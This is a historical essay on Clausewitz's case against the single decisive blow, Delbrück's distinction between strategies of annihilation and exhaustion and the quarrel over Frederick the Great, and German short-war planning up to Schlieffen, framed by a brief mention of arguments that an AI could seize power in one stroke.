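# Annihilation, exhaustion and the short-war illusion: military theory and AI takeover arguments

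## Clausewitz on how wars are decided

Military theorists have long disagreed about how to win a war. A strategy of annihilation aims to leave the enemy's forces unable to fight on, usually by means of a decisive battle. The term refers to armies, not populations. A strategy of exhaustion aims to make settling better for the enemy than continuing the war, and treats battle as one means among several. The disagreement has practical consequences, because governments have more than once gone to war believing that an opening blow would decide everything and then fought for years. Historians call this belief the short-war illusion, a phrase that first became popular as a description of German policy in 1914. Some writers now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, that an advanced AI system could seize power over humanity in a single stroke.

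Much of the vocabulary in these disputes comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who directed the war college in Berlin from 1818 to 1830. He left a long, unfinished manuscript at his death, which was published in 1832 as *Vom Kriege* (*On War*). Christopher Bassford notes in *Clausewitz and His Works* that the American war colleges adopted it as a key text between 1976 and 1981, and that its ideas have often appeared in garbled form in American military writing.

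### Two kinds of war

In *On War*, Clausewitz divides wars into two kinds, most plainly in a note of 10 July 1827 now printed at the front of the book. In the first kind, the attacker aims to overthrow the enemy, either by destroying it as a political power or merely by disarming it and dictating the peace. In the second, the attacker wants some conquests on the frontier, to keep or to trade away at the settlement. Clausewitz allowed that a war could pass from one kind into the other, but he thought their tendencies so different that a theory had to keep them separate. The historian Hans Delbrück later drew on this note for his own distinction between two strategies.

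Clausewitz added to his distinction between two kinds of war the proposition that war is only a continuation of state policy by other means. Policy therefore determines what a war is for and how much effort it deserves. But a limited aim does not guarantee a limited war. In Clausewitz's account, Frederick the Great could safely push into Austrian territory in the 1740s and 1750s to gain time and strength, because the commanders opposing him were cautious men acting on others' authority. The governments of Austria in 1805 and 1809 and Prussia in 1806 also had a modest aim, to drive the French back over the Rhine, but they faced Napoleon. Clausewitz thought they should have considered the whole chain of likely events, in success and in failure, before taking the first step.

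Clausewitz meant to rework the entire book around these two ideas but died before he could. In 1827 he called the first six books a mass still without form, and the chapters for Book VIII a track roughly cleared. In another note, left with the manuscript, he described Book VI as a mere essay that he would have remodelled completely. His main passages on the center of gravity are in Books VI and VIII, so they come from parts of the work he considered unfinished.

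### Why war is not a single blow

Book I opens by treating war in the abstract, as a duel on a large scale in which each side tries to force the other to do its will. Clausewitz identifies three pressures that drive both sides to escalate. A side that uses force without restraint gains an advantage over an opponent who holds back, so the opponent must do the same. Until a side has disarmed its enemy, it has to fear being disarmed itself. And each side sets its effort against the enemy's means and strength of will, which prompts the enemy to do likewise. By this logic, both sides exert themselves to the utmost, without a pause, until one of them is defenseless. In Book VIII he calls war in this form absolute war.

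Real wars almost never look like that. For reality to match the abstraction, Clausewitz argues, three conditions would have to hold:

- the war would have to break out suddenly, as an isolated act with no connection to the earlier history of the states;
- it would have to consist of one decision, or of several simultaneous ones;
- its result would have to be complete in itself, with no later political reaction to reckon with.

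He rejects the first condition because the opponents already know each other. Each can roughly judge what the other will do tomorrow from what it is and does today, so neither has to prepare for a perfect enemy.

Clausewitz's second condition matters most for any theory of the knockout blow, an opening attack meant to decide a war before the victim can recover or mobilize. In its heading, he denies that war consists of "a single instantaneous blow" in J. J. Graham's Victorian translation, or "a single short blow" in the modern version by Michael Howard and Peter Paret. He first argues that one decision would end every war if the belligerents raised, or could raise, all their means at once. Defeat reduces the loser's means, and a loser who had committed everything to the first clash would have nothing left for a second. Any later fighting would only be a continuation of the first clash.

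Clausewitz argues that a state cannot use all its resources for war at once. He divides these resources into the armed forces, the country and its allies. A state can send its whole field army into action on one day, but it cannot do the same with its fortresses, rivers, mountains and people unless the country is so small that the first act of the war takes in all of it. Allies act on their own calculations. They often join only after the war has begun, or increase their help precisely because one side is losing and they want to restore the balance. Clausewitz adds that the resources a state cannot use immediately are often a far larger share of the whole than one would suppose, and that they often make up for a severe first defeat.

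Clausewitz asserts that last claim in Book I and promises to support it later. Some of the support comes from the historical survey in Book VIII. Eighteenth-century monarchs, as Clausewitz describes them, fought with a small professional army funded from a treasury of known size. If the army dispersed, they could not get another, and they had nothing behind it. Then in 1793 the French state put the strength of a nation of thirty million into the field, and within two decades its enemies in Spain, Austria, Russia and Prussia had learned to do the same. This implies, though he doesn't say so, that the reserves that make a single blow insufficient varied, from small in 1750 to very large in 1813. His argument is conditional throughout, and its force in a given case depends on how much of the defender's strength the first act can reach.

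Clausewitz says that the first decision in a war, though not the only one, influences everything after it, and that the greater it is, the greater its influence. The possibility of later decisions is therefore no argument for a weak opening. He thinks the reason people hold back at the start is psychological. They shrink from full effort when they can take refuge in a later chance. The enemy notices this and reduces his own effort in turn, which is one way real wars fall short of the extreme.

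Clausewitz addresses the third condition briefly, arguing that even the final outcome of a war is not always absolute, because the defeated state often regards it as a passing evil that politics may later repair. Prussia, his own country, is the obvious example, though he discusses it elsewhere. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, but in 1813, with half its former population and neither money nor credit, it fielded an army twice as strong as the one it had lost.

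Clausewitz still accepted that a blow can be decisive. He thought that Napoleon had brought real war close to its absolute form, and that nobody would have believed this possible without Napoleon's campaigns. He concluded in Book VIII that theory should keep absolute war as a point of reference while leaving room for the half-hearted wars that fill most of history. It is uncertain how much weight he finally placed on the term "absolute war". Bassford (2023) argues that it occurs only in the first half of Book VIII and that Clausewitz had long abandoned it. If this is right, Clausewitz's case against the single blow is unaffected, since he makes it in Book I without the term.

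Book VII contains a rough test of how much a first blow can achieve. Clausewitz examined six well-known successes in surprising an army scattered in its quarters, which many of his contemporaries regarded as the height of offensive skill. At Tuttlingen in 1643 the French lost their general and 7,000 of 16,000 men, and at Mergentheim Marshal Turenne lost 3,000 of 8,000. Clausewitz was willing to compare these two with a victory in battle. The other four achieved much less. For example, when Turenne surprised the allies in Alsace in 1674, they lost perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 of 50,000 men. They retreated across the Rhine, but Clausewitz attributed this largely to quarrels among their generals and the nearness of the river. He warned commanders not to expect more from such an attack than it can give. Six cases are few, but because he chose successes, they should make the method look more effective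 than it was.

### The center of gravity

An attacker who cannot end a war with a single blow must still choose where to strike, and Clausewitz used an idea from mechanics to explain how. In physics, the center of gravity is the point about which a body's weight balances, and a push there upsets the whole body. Clausewitz applies this idea to armies in *Defence of a Theatre of War*, a chapter in Book VI. He argues that the effect of a victory depends on the size of the defeated force, so a blow is most effective where the enemy has concentrated the most troops, and that a larger attacking force is more certain to succeed.

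In Book VIII Clausewitz extends the idea from the battlefield to the state. He says the planner should use the dominant circumstances of both sides to identify the center of power and movement on which everything depends. For Alexander, Gustavus Adolphus, Charles XII and Frederick the Great, this center was the army, and its destruction would have ended any of their careers. In a country torn by factions, it is usually the capital. For a small state that relies on a powerful protector, it is the protector's army. In an alliance it is the members' common interest, and in a popular rising it is the chief leader and public opinion.

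The campaigns Clausewitz had lived through showed how much what it took to end a war could vary. In 1805 Napoleon held Vienna and two-thirds of the Austrian lands but had no peace until he won at Austerlitz. Clausewitz believed that in 1792 the German armies could have ended the war for a time just by reaching Paris, because the revolutionary armies were still weak. By 1807 Napoleon had overrun all of Prussia but still needed a clear victory over the Russian army supporting it. The battle of Eylau was indecisive, but he won that victory at Friedland.

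Clausewitz qualified his idea of a center of gravity in ways that later users have tended to forget. He thought that defeating the enemy's army was the surest way to begin, whatever the center might be. He did not expect one blow at the center to be enough. If the enemy loses his balance, the attacker must keep striking in the same direction and give him no time to recover. There may also be no single center. If one member of a coalition carries the others, the attacker can defeat them all by defeating that member, but if each has its own interest in the war and its own means of waging it, the attacker has to fight several separate wars.

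Scholars still dispute what "center of gravity" means, partly because of the translations. In his 2003 article *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity*, Antulio Echevarria argues that it is a focal point that holds an enemy's system together. He points out that Clausewitz never used the German word for "source" when discussing it and never equated it with a strength. A soldier's strength lies in his muscles, brain and weapons, while his center of gravity is only the point about which he balances. An enemy therefore has a center of gravity only if its parts depend on one another closely enough for a blow in one place to affect all the others.

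Echevarria's best evidence is a case from Book II. In February 1814 Napoleon beat Blücher's Prussians, turned away to drive back Schwarzenberg's Austrians, finished off neither, and lost to both a month later. Clausewitz thought he should have kept attacking Blücher, who had fewer troops but whose initiative drove the rest of the alliance. Anyone looking for the largest mass of troops would have picked Schwarzenberg. The wording of Book VI counts against Echevarria's interpretation, because Clausewitz there places the center of gravity where the forces are most concentrated. Echevarria has to take that to mean whatever causes them to concentrate, which is a plausible reading but not the only possible one.

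American doctrine has tended to define centers of gravity as strengths. The official definition of the time, quoted in Echevarria (2012), *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy*, begins "source of power". Echevarria also describes the accompanying planning method, citing an article by Joseph Strange and Richard Iron for the details. In this method, a center of gravity has critical capabilities, such as armored striking power, which depend on critical requirements, such as lines of communication. Some of these requirements are vulnerable, such as a poorly defended transport network, and planners attack them to weaken the center. The method has the advantage that a staff can follow it step by step. Echevarria objects that it identifies clusters of important capabilities, which every enemy has, and treats them as the point on which the enemy's cohesion depends, which some enemies lack.

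The case for dropping the center of gravity from planning altogether starts with how little people agree on how to apply it. In the Gulf War of 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf named three Iraqi centers of gravity, while his air commander, Charles Horner, named twelve. The air theorist John Warden had already multiplied them with his scheme of rings. Two officers whom Echevarria cites report that staffs can argue for days over the enemy's center and that the strongest personality usually wins. A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army website, complains that colleagues settle on answers such as "tempo" or "cohesion", which are of no practical use. Echevarria partly blames Clausewitz, who gave examples and appealed to judgment but offered no procedure for finding a center, and who tried to reduce to one point an activity whose elements keep changing in relation to one another. Echevarria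 adds that nobody has systematically tested whether the theory is true.

He would still keep the concept for wars in which the aim is the enemy's complete collapse and the enemy is connected enough to collapse as a whole, but he wants planners to learn when it is not worth using. He also raises a danger that Clausewitz did not discuss. Even after a fatal blow to its true center, the enemy might do unacceptable damage, as a spider's legs go on striking after its death.

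### Friction and the culminating point

Even a well-chosen blow is subject to what Clausewitz called friction, the accidents, delays and errors that make real war differ from war on paper. In Book VIII he asks why the hostility between two states does not discharge all at once, like electricity. He answers that the many interests and circumstances inside each state disrupt any leader's plan, however logical. He adds that people act more on impressions and feelings than on strict inference. Even if the leader never loses sight of the aim, all the others whose cooperation he needs may do so, and he seldom has the force to overcome the inertia of the whole state.

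In discussing surprise attacks, Clausewitz advises against keeping the cavalry in one large body, since the first village, the smallest bridge or a thicket would stop it. Such friction hinders defenders too, but a plan that stakes everything on one moment is more exposed to it because, as Clausewitz reasons in Book I, if a war consisted of a single decision, nobody could repair an omission afterwards.

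Even a successful attack becomes harder to sustain as it advances. The army must besiege or watch the fortresses it passes, leave garrisons in the towns and guard a lengthening line of communication with exposed flanks. Its replacements have farther to travel, while the defender retreats toward his own. Other powers may become alarmed and help the defender. The defender may also fight harder, and the attacker may slacken once the danger seems over. Clausewitz compares the conquering army to a lamp whose oil sinks ever farther from the flame until the light goes out.

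The attacker also gains as he advances, because the defender usually loses more men than he does, along with provinces, stores, organization, allies and confidence. Sometimes the defender's losses mount faster than the attacker's, and the defender collapses first. But Clausewitz held that in most wars the balance shifts against the attacker until he reaches the culminating point, where he has just enough strength left to go on the defensive and wait for peace. If he advances beyond it, the defender's counterattack is usually much more violent than the original attack. The attacker's defence is also weak. He can still use the terrain, but he has no prepared theatre of war, the population is against him, and his presence on foreign soil gives the enemy a reason to act.

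In 1812 Napoleon took Moscow and what Clausewitz counts as half of Russia, but the size of the country gave belated Russian preparations time to take effect, and an army of 120,000 remained undefeated on the Kaluga road. Because he had not beaten that army, his conquests brought no peace and eventually ruined him. Clausewitz did not think the campaign was hopeless from the start. He wrote that if Napoleon had beaten the army, peace would have been about as certain as such things can be. On his account, Napoleon failed because he did not fight the decisive battle at the right time, and the length of the advance then turned that omission into a catastrophe.

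An attacker can pass the culminating point without noticing it. Clausewitz explains this partly by momentum. A commander intent on a goal is slow to feel the force of reasons against it, and meanwhile his army keeps moving. Clausewitz compares this to a horse pulling a load uphill, which may find it easier to go on than to stop. The other cause is that the commander has to guess how others will react. He doesn't know whether the enemy's army will harden or fall apart after the first blow, whether the enemy state will collapse or fight back harder, or whether other powers will take fright or take up arms. Clausewitz thought most generals respond to this uncertainty by stopping too early, while the boldest often go too far.

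## Delbrück's two strategies and the quarrel over them

Hans Delbrück (1848–1929), a historian at the University of Berlin, made two strategies out of Clausewitz's two kinds of war. He had served in the Franco-Prussian War and left the reserve as a first lieutenant, a rank that carried little weight with the staff officers he later argued with. Academics were not much more welcoming. In the preface to the last volume of his main work, *Geschichte der Kriegskunst* (History of the Art of War), Delbrück (1920) recalled that Leopold von Ranke, the most eminent German historian of the time, had rejected his plan for the work outright. Theodor Mommsen, the historian of Rome, thanked him for the first volume but said he would hardly find time to read it.

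### From two aims to two strategies

In a note of 1827, Clausewitz sorted wars by what the attacker wants. Delbrück added that each aim tends to go with its own way of fighting. Under a strategy of annihilation, the commander seeks out the enemy's main army to destroy it in battle, and judges every march, siege and occupied province by whether it brings that battle closer. Delbrück called this a single-pole strategy because it centers on battle alone. Under a strategy of exhaustion, the commander moves between two poles, battle and maneuver. He may still fight often and hard, but he can also gain by taking a province, threatening the enemy's supplies or keeping his own army intact until the other side's money runs out.

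One of the fairest early summaries of Delbrück's view comes from an opponent, the Prussian officer Dobrogost von Malachowski, in his 1884 article on Frederick the Great's "methodical warfare", *Die methodische Kriegführung Friedrichs des Großen*. In his summary, strategy since Napoleon has sought the decision only in destroying the enemy's forces in battle, whereas the older strategy also valued land and positions won by maneuver in their own right. Malachowski thought this was correct as far as it went, but he objected to where Delbrück placed Frederick.

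In Delbrück's theory, the choice between the strategies depends on a state's political aim, its means and the balance of forces. A ruler who wants to keep one province has less reason to overthrow his enemy than one who wants to dictate terms in the enemy's capital. But a state may want to overthrow its enemy and be unable to, because its army is too small, too costly to replace or tied to its supply depots. Delbrück therefore did not treat exhaustion as the inferior form. If a general lacks the means for annihilation, it is a mistake to attempt it, and wearing the enemy down may be the best anyone could do in his position. Many German officers disagreed. They regarded the Napoleonic method as the true nature of war and the older one as a deviation.

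Delbrück believed he was completing Clausewitz's thought. In *Hans Delbrück i narodziny nowoczesnej historii wojskowości*, a largely sympathetic study, the Polish historian Michał Faszcza (2024) doubts that *On War* supports this. The book's general discussion of strategy does not divide it into two kinds. Clausewitz refers directly to wearing the enemy down only in Book I, and Delbrück had to infer the rest, mainly from passages on the Russian campaign of 1812. Since Clausewitz died before he could revise the book, nobody can show whether he would have accepted or rejected two strategies. Antulio Echevarria goes further. In a 2012 message quoted in *Annihilation vs. Attrition* (Marinus, 2021), a *Marine Corps Gazette* article, he says there is no evidence that Clausewitz was moving toward such a division. Clausewitz defined strategy as the use of engagements for the purpose of the war. Echevarria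 reads this as already including maneuver, because maneuver puts an army in the best position to fight or to threaten a fight.

Delbrück claimed less for his two strategies than his critics often assumed. Faszcza points out that he thought they were the basic forms in most European wars, not that every war fitted one of them, and that he never denied that a state could change its strategy during a war.

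Both of Delbrück's terms are awkward to translate. *Niederwerfung* means throwing down or overthrow, and *Ermattung* means tiring out. The usual English word for the first is "annihilation", which suggests slaughter and is closer to another German word, *Vernichtung*. Delbrück's opponents did use *Vernichtung*, but they didn't mean slaughter either. Malachowski writes that in 1757 Frederick wanted to annihilate an Austrian army in Prague by making it surrender. English writers have translated *Ermattung* as exhaustion, erosion or attrition. "Attrition" is the most confusing of these, because it also means the ordinary loss of men and equipment in every war, including one that ends in a single great battle. The Soviet theorist Aleksandr Svechin, who adopted Delbrück's two terms in the 1920s, used Russian words that Marinus translates as "destruction" and "starvation".

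### Frederick and Pericles

Delbrück's test case was Frederick the Great in the Seven Years' War of 1756–63. By 1757 Frederick faced Austria, France, Russia, Sweden and much of the Holy Roman Empire. Malachowski, who was arguing against Delbrück, put Frederick's strength that year at about 160,000 men in the field army and 50,000 auxiliaries, against more than 400,000 enemies. Frederick's main political aim was to keep Silesia, which he had taken from Austria in the 1740s.

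In Delbrück's view these conditions ruled out annihilation. As early as 1879 he argued that geography limited Frederick, who lacked the resources to overcome it. He thought it was an error to assume that an eighteenth-century state had anything like the capacity of the Prussia that defeated France in 1870. Faszcza adds three constraints that he says the officers neglected: the social makeup of the Prussian army, the limits of its supply system and the role of fortresses. Frederick could not march on Vienna and dictate a peace, so he could only use battles and maneuvers to stop his enemies from combining, and hope that they would tire of the war before he ran out of men.

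The course of the war fits this account. Frederick won famous victories over the French and their German allies at Rossbach in November 1757 and over the Austrians at Leuthen in December, but the war lasted more than five years longer. He kept Silesia at the peace of 1763. Exhaustion explains why Austria finally settled, but Prussia survived that long partly through luck, because the death of the Russian empress took its most dangerous enemy out of the war.

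In an article of 1889 and a book of 1890, Delbrück compared Frederick with Pericles, who led Athens into the Peloponnesian War in 431 BC. Athens had the stronger fleet, but its army was no match for that of Sparta and its allies. Pericles persuaded the Athenians to abandon their farms to the invaders, live behind the city's walls, bring in food by sea and raid the enemy's coast. He expected Sparta to give up once it saw that it could not win. Both men wanted to keep what their states already had, and neither had the means to overthrow his main enemy.

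The comparison also served a polemical purpose, because a critic who thought Pericles timid for refusing battle would have to explain why the same standard did not count against Frederick, the hero of Prussian military history. Delbrück made the point in a chapter he called a "methodological parody", which applied the General Staff's way of writing history to Frederick and reached absurd conclusions. Most of the officers did not recognize the parody. According to Faszcza, someone asked the Prussian minister of culture to explain how Delbrück had obtained his license to teach at a university.

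Pericles avoided major land battles altogether, while Frederick fought many and sometimes started them. Delbrück could say that a strategy with two poles allows for this difference, since Pericles stayed near maneuver and Frederick swung toward battle. But a category that covers both men is so broad that it is hard to say what a weaker commander would have to do to fall outside it.

### The officers' reply

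German historians call the dispute over Frederick the *Strategiestreit*, or strategy quarrel. It began when Delbrück criticized an officer's edition of Frederick's military testament of 1768 and continued, with interruptions, until 1920. It was heated partly because of what it implied about the army's own past. The General Staff's historians traced a line from Frederick through Clausewitz to Helmuth von Moltke, who had beaten Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. If Frederick belonged to an older school and Napoleon had invented the strategy of annihilation, then the method Moltke used against France came from Napoleon rather than Frederick.

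The officers' simplest argument was that Frederick sought battles and won them. Friedrich von Bernhardi, Delbrück's most persistent opponent, thought Frederick's offensives settled the question. Neither argument refutes Delbrück's theory, because exhaustion as he defined it includes both battles and offensives.

Malachowski had a better argument. He saw reluctance to shed blood as the essence of eighteenth-century warfare, because soldiers were expensive and hard to replace. Generals therefore chose the aim that was easiest to reach rather than the one that would do most to end the war, and tried to win by small gains. Malachowski insisted that Frederick did not fight this way. Frederick was outnumbered two to one and had to limit the area he defended, but within it he attacked each enemy army that came near and tried to put it out of action for a long time. Malachowski called this a strategic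 defensive on interior lines, meaning that Frederick stood between his enemies and could turn on them one at a time.

Malachowski compared such a defensive with Napoleon's campaigns of 1813 and 1814 and the German campaign in France in the winter of 1870–71 to show that it could be entirely modern. In December 1870, German headquarters ordered its armies to pursue a beaten enemy only far enough to scatter him, to give up distant towns if necessary, and to wait for new French forces to form before making another short attack. Malachowski saw no difference in principle between this and the Seven Years' War. He argued that if Frederick's campaigns belonged to the old school, so did Napoleon's and Moltke's, and only the stronger side could practice the modern strategy. He challenged Delbrück to say how Napoleon or Moltke would have done better with Frederick's numbers.

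He also had evidence that Frederick sometimes attempted more than his means allowed. After winning a battle outside Prague in the spring of 1757, the king surrounded the city, trapping an Austrian army of some 40,000 men, and hoped to capture all of them. To hold off a relieving army, he attacked it with too few troops while it held a strong position, and lost. Malachowski blamed this defeat, and the disaster at Kunersdorf in 1759, on Frederick's determination to destroy the enemy.

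Delbrück and Malachowski agreed that Frederick could not have conquered Austria in most years of the war, but they disagreed about what had held eighteenth-century commanders back. In 1904 the historian Reinhold Koser argued that Frederick's bad diplomatic position forced him to plan for a quick end to the war, which only annihilation could offer. Delbrück answered that neither Frederick nor his enemies had the means for annihilation. Malachowski had already disputed this claim about Frederick's enemies. He thought that after Kunersdorf a moderately determined general could have marched on Berlin and finished off Prussia, whose whole strength lay in the king's army. In his view, only a false doctrine stopped the Austrians and Russians from trying. If he was right, Delbrück's material conditions explain Frederick's choice better than his enemies'.

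The General Staff eventually moved toward Delbrück's view. In 1896 he published an article complaining that its official history of Frederick's wars had paid too little attention to the king's political aims, and so made him appear to fight only to destroy armies. Three years later the section of the staff that studied older wars conceded that Frederick could not have followed a strategy of annihilation under eighteenth-century conditions. Faszcza counts this as a victory for Delbrück and complains that later historians tend to leave it out. But the head of that section was on bad terms with Bernhardi and had his own doubts about Frederick's influence on Napoleon, so the concession may reflect a change of personnel as well as the strength of the argument. The hostility also continued, and in 1919 Delbrück was still complaining that nobody known to be his pupil had been able to get a post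 at the War Academy.

Other critics looked for a middle position. Max Jähns, an officer and scholar who had already accepted some of Delbrück's conclusions, suggested in 1900 that Frederick began the war hoping for a decision by battle and moved to a strategy of exhaustion as it went on. In 1920 Otto Hintze, a leading historian of Prussia, reopened the quarrel with an article on the testament of 1768, and Delbrück accused him of stirring up an artificial controversy. Hintze replied that Delbrück had misunderstood Clausewitz, but he granted that Frederick could have used both strategies at different stages. He concluded that both sides had been right and that it was pointless to insist on one interpretation. Delbrück himself held that a state can change its strategy in mid-war, so he could have accepted much of this reply. The siege of Prague looks like an attempt at annihilation, unlike the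 defensive campaigns of later years.

The two sides can also be reconciled if they were discussing different levels of war. On this reading, Malachowski was describing what Frederick tried to do to the army in front of him, and Delbrück was describing how Frederick could expect the whole war to end. A commander can destroy one army after another to persuade a coalition to give up. General Hugo von Freytag-Loringhoven, who wrote part of the official history, came close to this view when he said that Delbrück had confused types of war with types of strategy. Prussian writers of the period used the word "strategy" for both levels, and had no separate term for what armies now call the operational level, the planning of campaigns that connects single battles to the purpose of a war.

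This view explains much of the quarrel, but not all of it. Koser's claim was about the whole war, and he and Delbrück did disagree about whether Frederick had set out to end it quickly.

### From exhaustion to attrition

The distinction reached most English-speaking readers through Gordon Craig, a historian of Germany, who wrote the chapter on Delbrück in *Makers of Modern Strategy* (1943). Thomas Bruscino, who teaches at the US Army War College, traces its later history in an article for War Room, the college's online journal. Craig kept the single and double poles and translated the two strategies as annihilation and exhaustion. His examples were Alexander, Caesar and Napoleon for annihilation, and Pericles, Gustavus Adolphus and Frederick for exhaustion. He also credited Delbrück with showing that no single theory of strategy could be correct for every age. American soldiers took little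 notice of the distinction for thirty years.

In 1973 the historian Russell Weigley built *The American Way of War* around Delbrück's distinction between annihilation and exhaustion, but left out his two poles of battle and manoeuvre. Weigley kept the word "annihilation" for the overthrow of the enemy's military power, but called the alternative a strategy of "attrition, exhaustion, or erosion", as though the three were the same. He added that it usually suits a strategist who is too weak to overthrow the enemy directly. This makes exhaustion look more like a second choice than it did in Delbrück's account, which connected it with limited aims as well as limited means, since even a strong state may have limited aims.

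Weigley argued that the United States had come to prefer annihilation, and that this had served it badly in Vietnam. According to Bruscino, many officers drew the opposite lesson, that politicians had forced attrition on the army and that only annihilation was a proper use of American force. In 2002 the historian Brian Linn pointed out that Weigley used his two terms ambiguously and sometimes swapped them, and that the United States had also followed strategies, such as deterrence, that fit neither. Weigley accepted the criticism, but Marinus finds that he mixed up the terms again while doing so, and that a statement of American joint doctrine updated in 2017 still treated them as equivalent.

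### Whether the distinction makes sense

Bruscino wants soldiers to stop using the distinction. His main objection is that either strategy can be the means to the other. An army can wear its enemy down until nothing is left, which is annihilation through attrition. It can also wear down a large enemy by wiping out its units one after another, which is attrition through annihilation. If so, an observer can't tell which strategy an army is following from what it is doing.

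Bruscino also finds the theory's structure confused. Battle is the only pole of one strategy and one of two poles in the other, so the two are not opposites. Treating them as the ends of a scale wrongly implies progress from one to the other, for example that attrition is easier or that annihilation is better. If they are the ends of a spectrum, every war falls somewhere on it and the theory is no help to a planner. Bruscino cites the quarrel over Frederick as evidence, since decades of research never established which category Frederick belonged in, and he believes that the same confusion affected German planning for Verdun in 1916. He says that American officers who learned the two categories still tend to offer politicians a choice between overwhelming force and no war at all.

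Much of this is fair, especially against Weigley. The best reply uses a distinction that Petersen (2012) had drawn in *Clearing the Air*, in a different debate, about whether armies should prefer maneuver to attrition. Petersen says that attrition and maneuver are battlefield events. A force that loses a hundred tanks has suffered attrition, whatever anyone intended, and a brigade that gets behind the enemy has maneuvered. Annihilation and exhaustion describe how such events lead an enemy to give up, so they depend on what each side wants. Ten thousand casualties may end one state's war effort and hardly affect another's.

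On this reading, one strategy can use methods usually linked with the other without contradiction. Suppose an attacker kills and captures enemy soldiers month after month until the enemy has no army left. The process is attrition, but the war ends by annihilation because the enemy cannot go on fighting. Suppose another attacker destroys an army in an afternoon, and the enemy government could raise a new one but decides that the disputed province isn't worth it. The battle was a complete victory, but the war ends by exhaustion. Bruscino shows that campaigns do not sort neatly into two types, but not that these two endings are the same.

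Petersen concedes that the two strategies are always mixed in practice. Even after the Prussians had beaten the French field armies in 1870, they had to besiege Paris before France would make peace. Petersen also weakens the contrast by changing Delbrück's definitions. For him both strategies work on the enemy's will. Exhaustion chips away at it, and annihilation concentrates as much destruction as possible in a short time and a small space, so the main difference is pace. Delbrück's original contrast is more useful. It separates an enemy who can no longer fight from one who could but prefers to settle, though some cases are doubtful, such as an army that falls apart because its soldiers have stopped believing in the war.

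A spectrum between annihilation and exhaustion can also be meaningful, contrary to what Bruscino supposes, because the two ideas of victory depend on different facts. A plan for annihilation fails if the enemy can replace the forces it loses or has others out of reach. A plan for exhaustion fails if the enemy cares more about the outcome than the planner thought, or if the planner's own side tires first. A government that relies on both needs to know which it is counting on to end the war. Delbrück's distinction is still useful for that purpose because it separates two theories of how victory comes about, although the long argument over Frederick showed that it is a poor way to classify campaigns.

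## The case for a quick decision, and the campaign of 1914

For German officers before 1914, the best argument for a strategy of annihilation was that it had recently worked twice. Prussia went to war with Austria in June 1866 and won the battle of Königgrätz on 3 July, and Austria accepted preliminary peace terms later that month. In July 1870 France declared war on Prussia. Six weeks later the Germans had trapped one French field army in Metz and surrounded another at Sedan, where it surrendered along with the emperor, Napoleon III.

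Helmuth von Moltke directed both campaigns as chief of the Prussian General Staff. Historians call him the Elder because a nephew of the same name held the post in 1914. Several hundred thousand men cannot march or feed themselves along one road, so Moltke sent separate armies to the frontier by different railway lines, moved them toward the enemy from different directions and brought them together only to fight. If the timing worked, they reached the enemy's flanks as well as his front. Moltke planned the mobilization and opening deployment in detail, but he thought operations were too unpredictable to plan any further. He told his subordinates what he wanted and let them decide how to do it.

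German strategists took these wars as evidence that a state could still win as decisively as Napoleon had. The reasoning is strong but incomplete. A government that has lost its army cannot protect its capital or gain time to train another, so it has to settle. A short war does less harm to both sides than a long one. It also gives neutral states little time to join the loser, and no great power helped Austria or France.

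Neither war was quite so simple. In *War Without Policy*, a master's paper on the German army and Clausewitz, Pfitzner (2022) points out that Prussia did not want to defeat Austria totally in 1866, because that would have had political consequences. Prussia annexed none of Austria's own provinces. Austria had another army on its way back from Italy and could have fought on, but the terms were mild enough to accept. Peace came quickly both because Prussia had won the battle and because it asked for little.

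The war with France continued after Sedan. On 4 September 1870 a republican government took power in Paris and declared all-out war. The French destroyed bridges, railways and telegraph lines in the Germans' path, carried off food and livestock, and raised new armies, which by February 1871 had grown to 950,200 men. Irregular fighters attacked the German supply lines so often that Moltke had to use 110,000 men to guard them. By December he was planning to carry the war into the south of France and destroy its remaining resources. The German civilian government objected, and once Paris had fallen, nearly five months after Sedan, it negotiated an end to the war.

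A defender of annihilation can answer that the new French armies lost. Most of France's trained soldiers were prisoners by the autumn, and the men who replaced them had too few officers and guns. On this view the first blow made the rest of the war winnable, so it did not have to end the war itself. That is a fair reading of 1870, and it agrees with Clausewitz on the influence of a first decision. But Germany could take those five months to win only because nobody attacked it on another front.

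By 1873, a year after France introduced conscription, the elder Moltke thought the French army too strong to beat quickly. He expected the next war to be against a coalition, in which Germany would have to turn on a second enemy before it could finish off the first. By 1877 his plans allowed for an incomplete victory, after which diplomats would negotiate the best peace they could, even one that restored the prewar borders. The historian Gerhard Ritter described this as a change from a strategy of annihilation to one of exhaustion. In 1987 the historian Foerster argued that Moltke had come to want only to deter war. Another historian, Robert Foley, thinks Foerster exaggerated, because Moltke still believed that Germany could win at least a partial success in war and that this would make peace easier to negotiate. Foley adds that Moltke never dealt with the possibility that a beaten enemy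 would refuse to make peace, as France had in September 1870.

### Why Schlieffen wanted a short war

Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed the General Staff from 1891 until the end of 1905, was in a worse position. In 1890 the kaiser had declined to renew Germany's treaty with Russia, and Russia then allied with France. Schlieffen concluded, for two separate reasons, that Germany needed a short war.

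One was economic. In *The Schlieffen Plan*, Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross (2014) quote an article he published after his retirement, in which he wrote that no state could "pursue a strategy of attrition if maintaining millions requires billions." ("Attrition" here means Delbrück's strategy of exhaustion.) Conscription had taken millions of men out of farms and factories, and the state had to feed and pay them. The army's service regulations of 1 January 1910, quoted by an anonymous author on the website Weapons and Warfare, gave similar reasons for seeking a quick decision, including the cost of war and the disruption of trade, industry and agriculture. According to Oliver Stein's encyclopedia article *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2021), officials in the Prussian War Ministry assumed that modern economies were so sensitive that whichever side lost the early battles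 would give up.

The economic argument favors an early attack only for a country that expects to be exhausted before its enemies. If no industrial country can sustain a long war, then France and Russia could not sustain one either, and Germany could have held its frontiers and waited for them to become exhausted.

Schlieffen's other reason was that Germany was such a country. Its two enemies together had more soldiers, and Britain might join them and cut off Germany's sea trade. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) contrasts his position with that of Frederick the Great, who had avoided battle, prolonged his war and left Prussia's economy exhausted. Schlieffen calculated that Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war. Its advantages were a well-trained army, a dense railway network and a central position between its enemies, all of which mattered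 most in the first weeks. Russia needed longer to assemble its forces, so if Germany could beat France before Russia was ready, it could fight its enemies one at a time and might defeat both.

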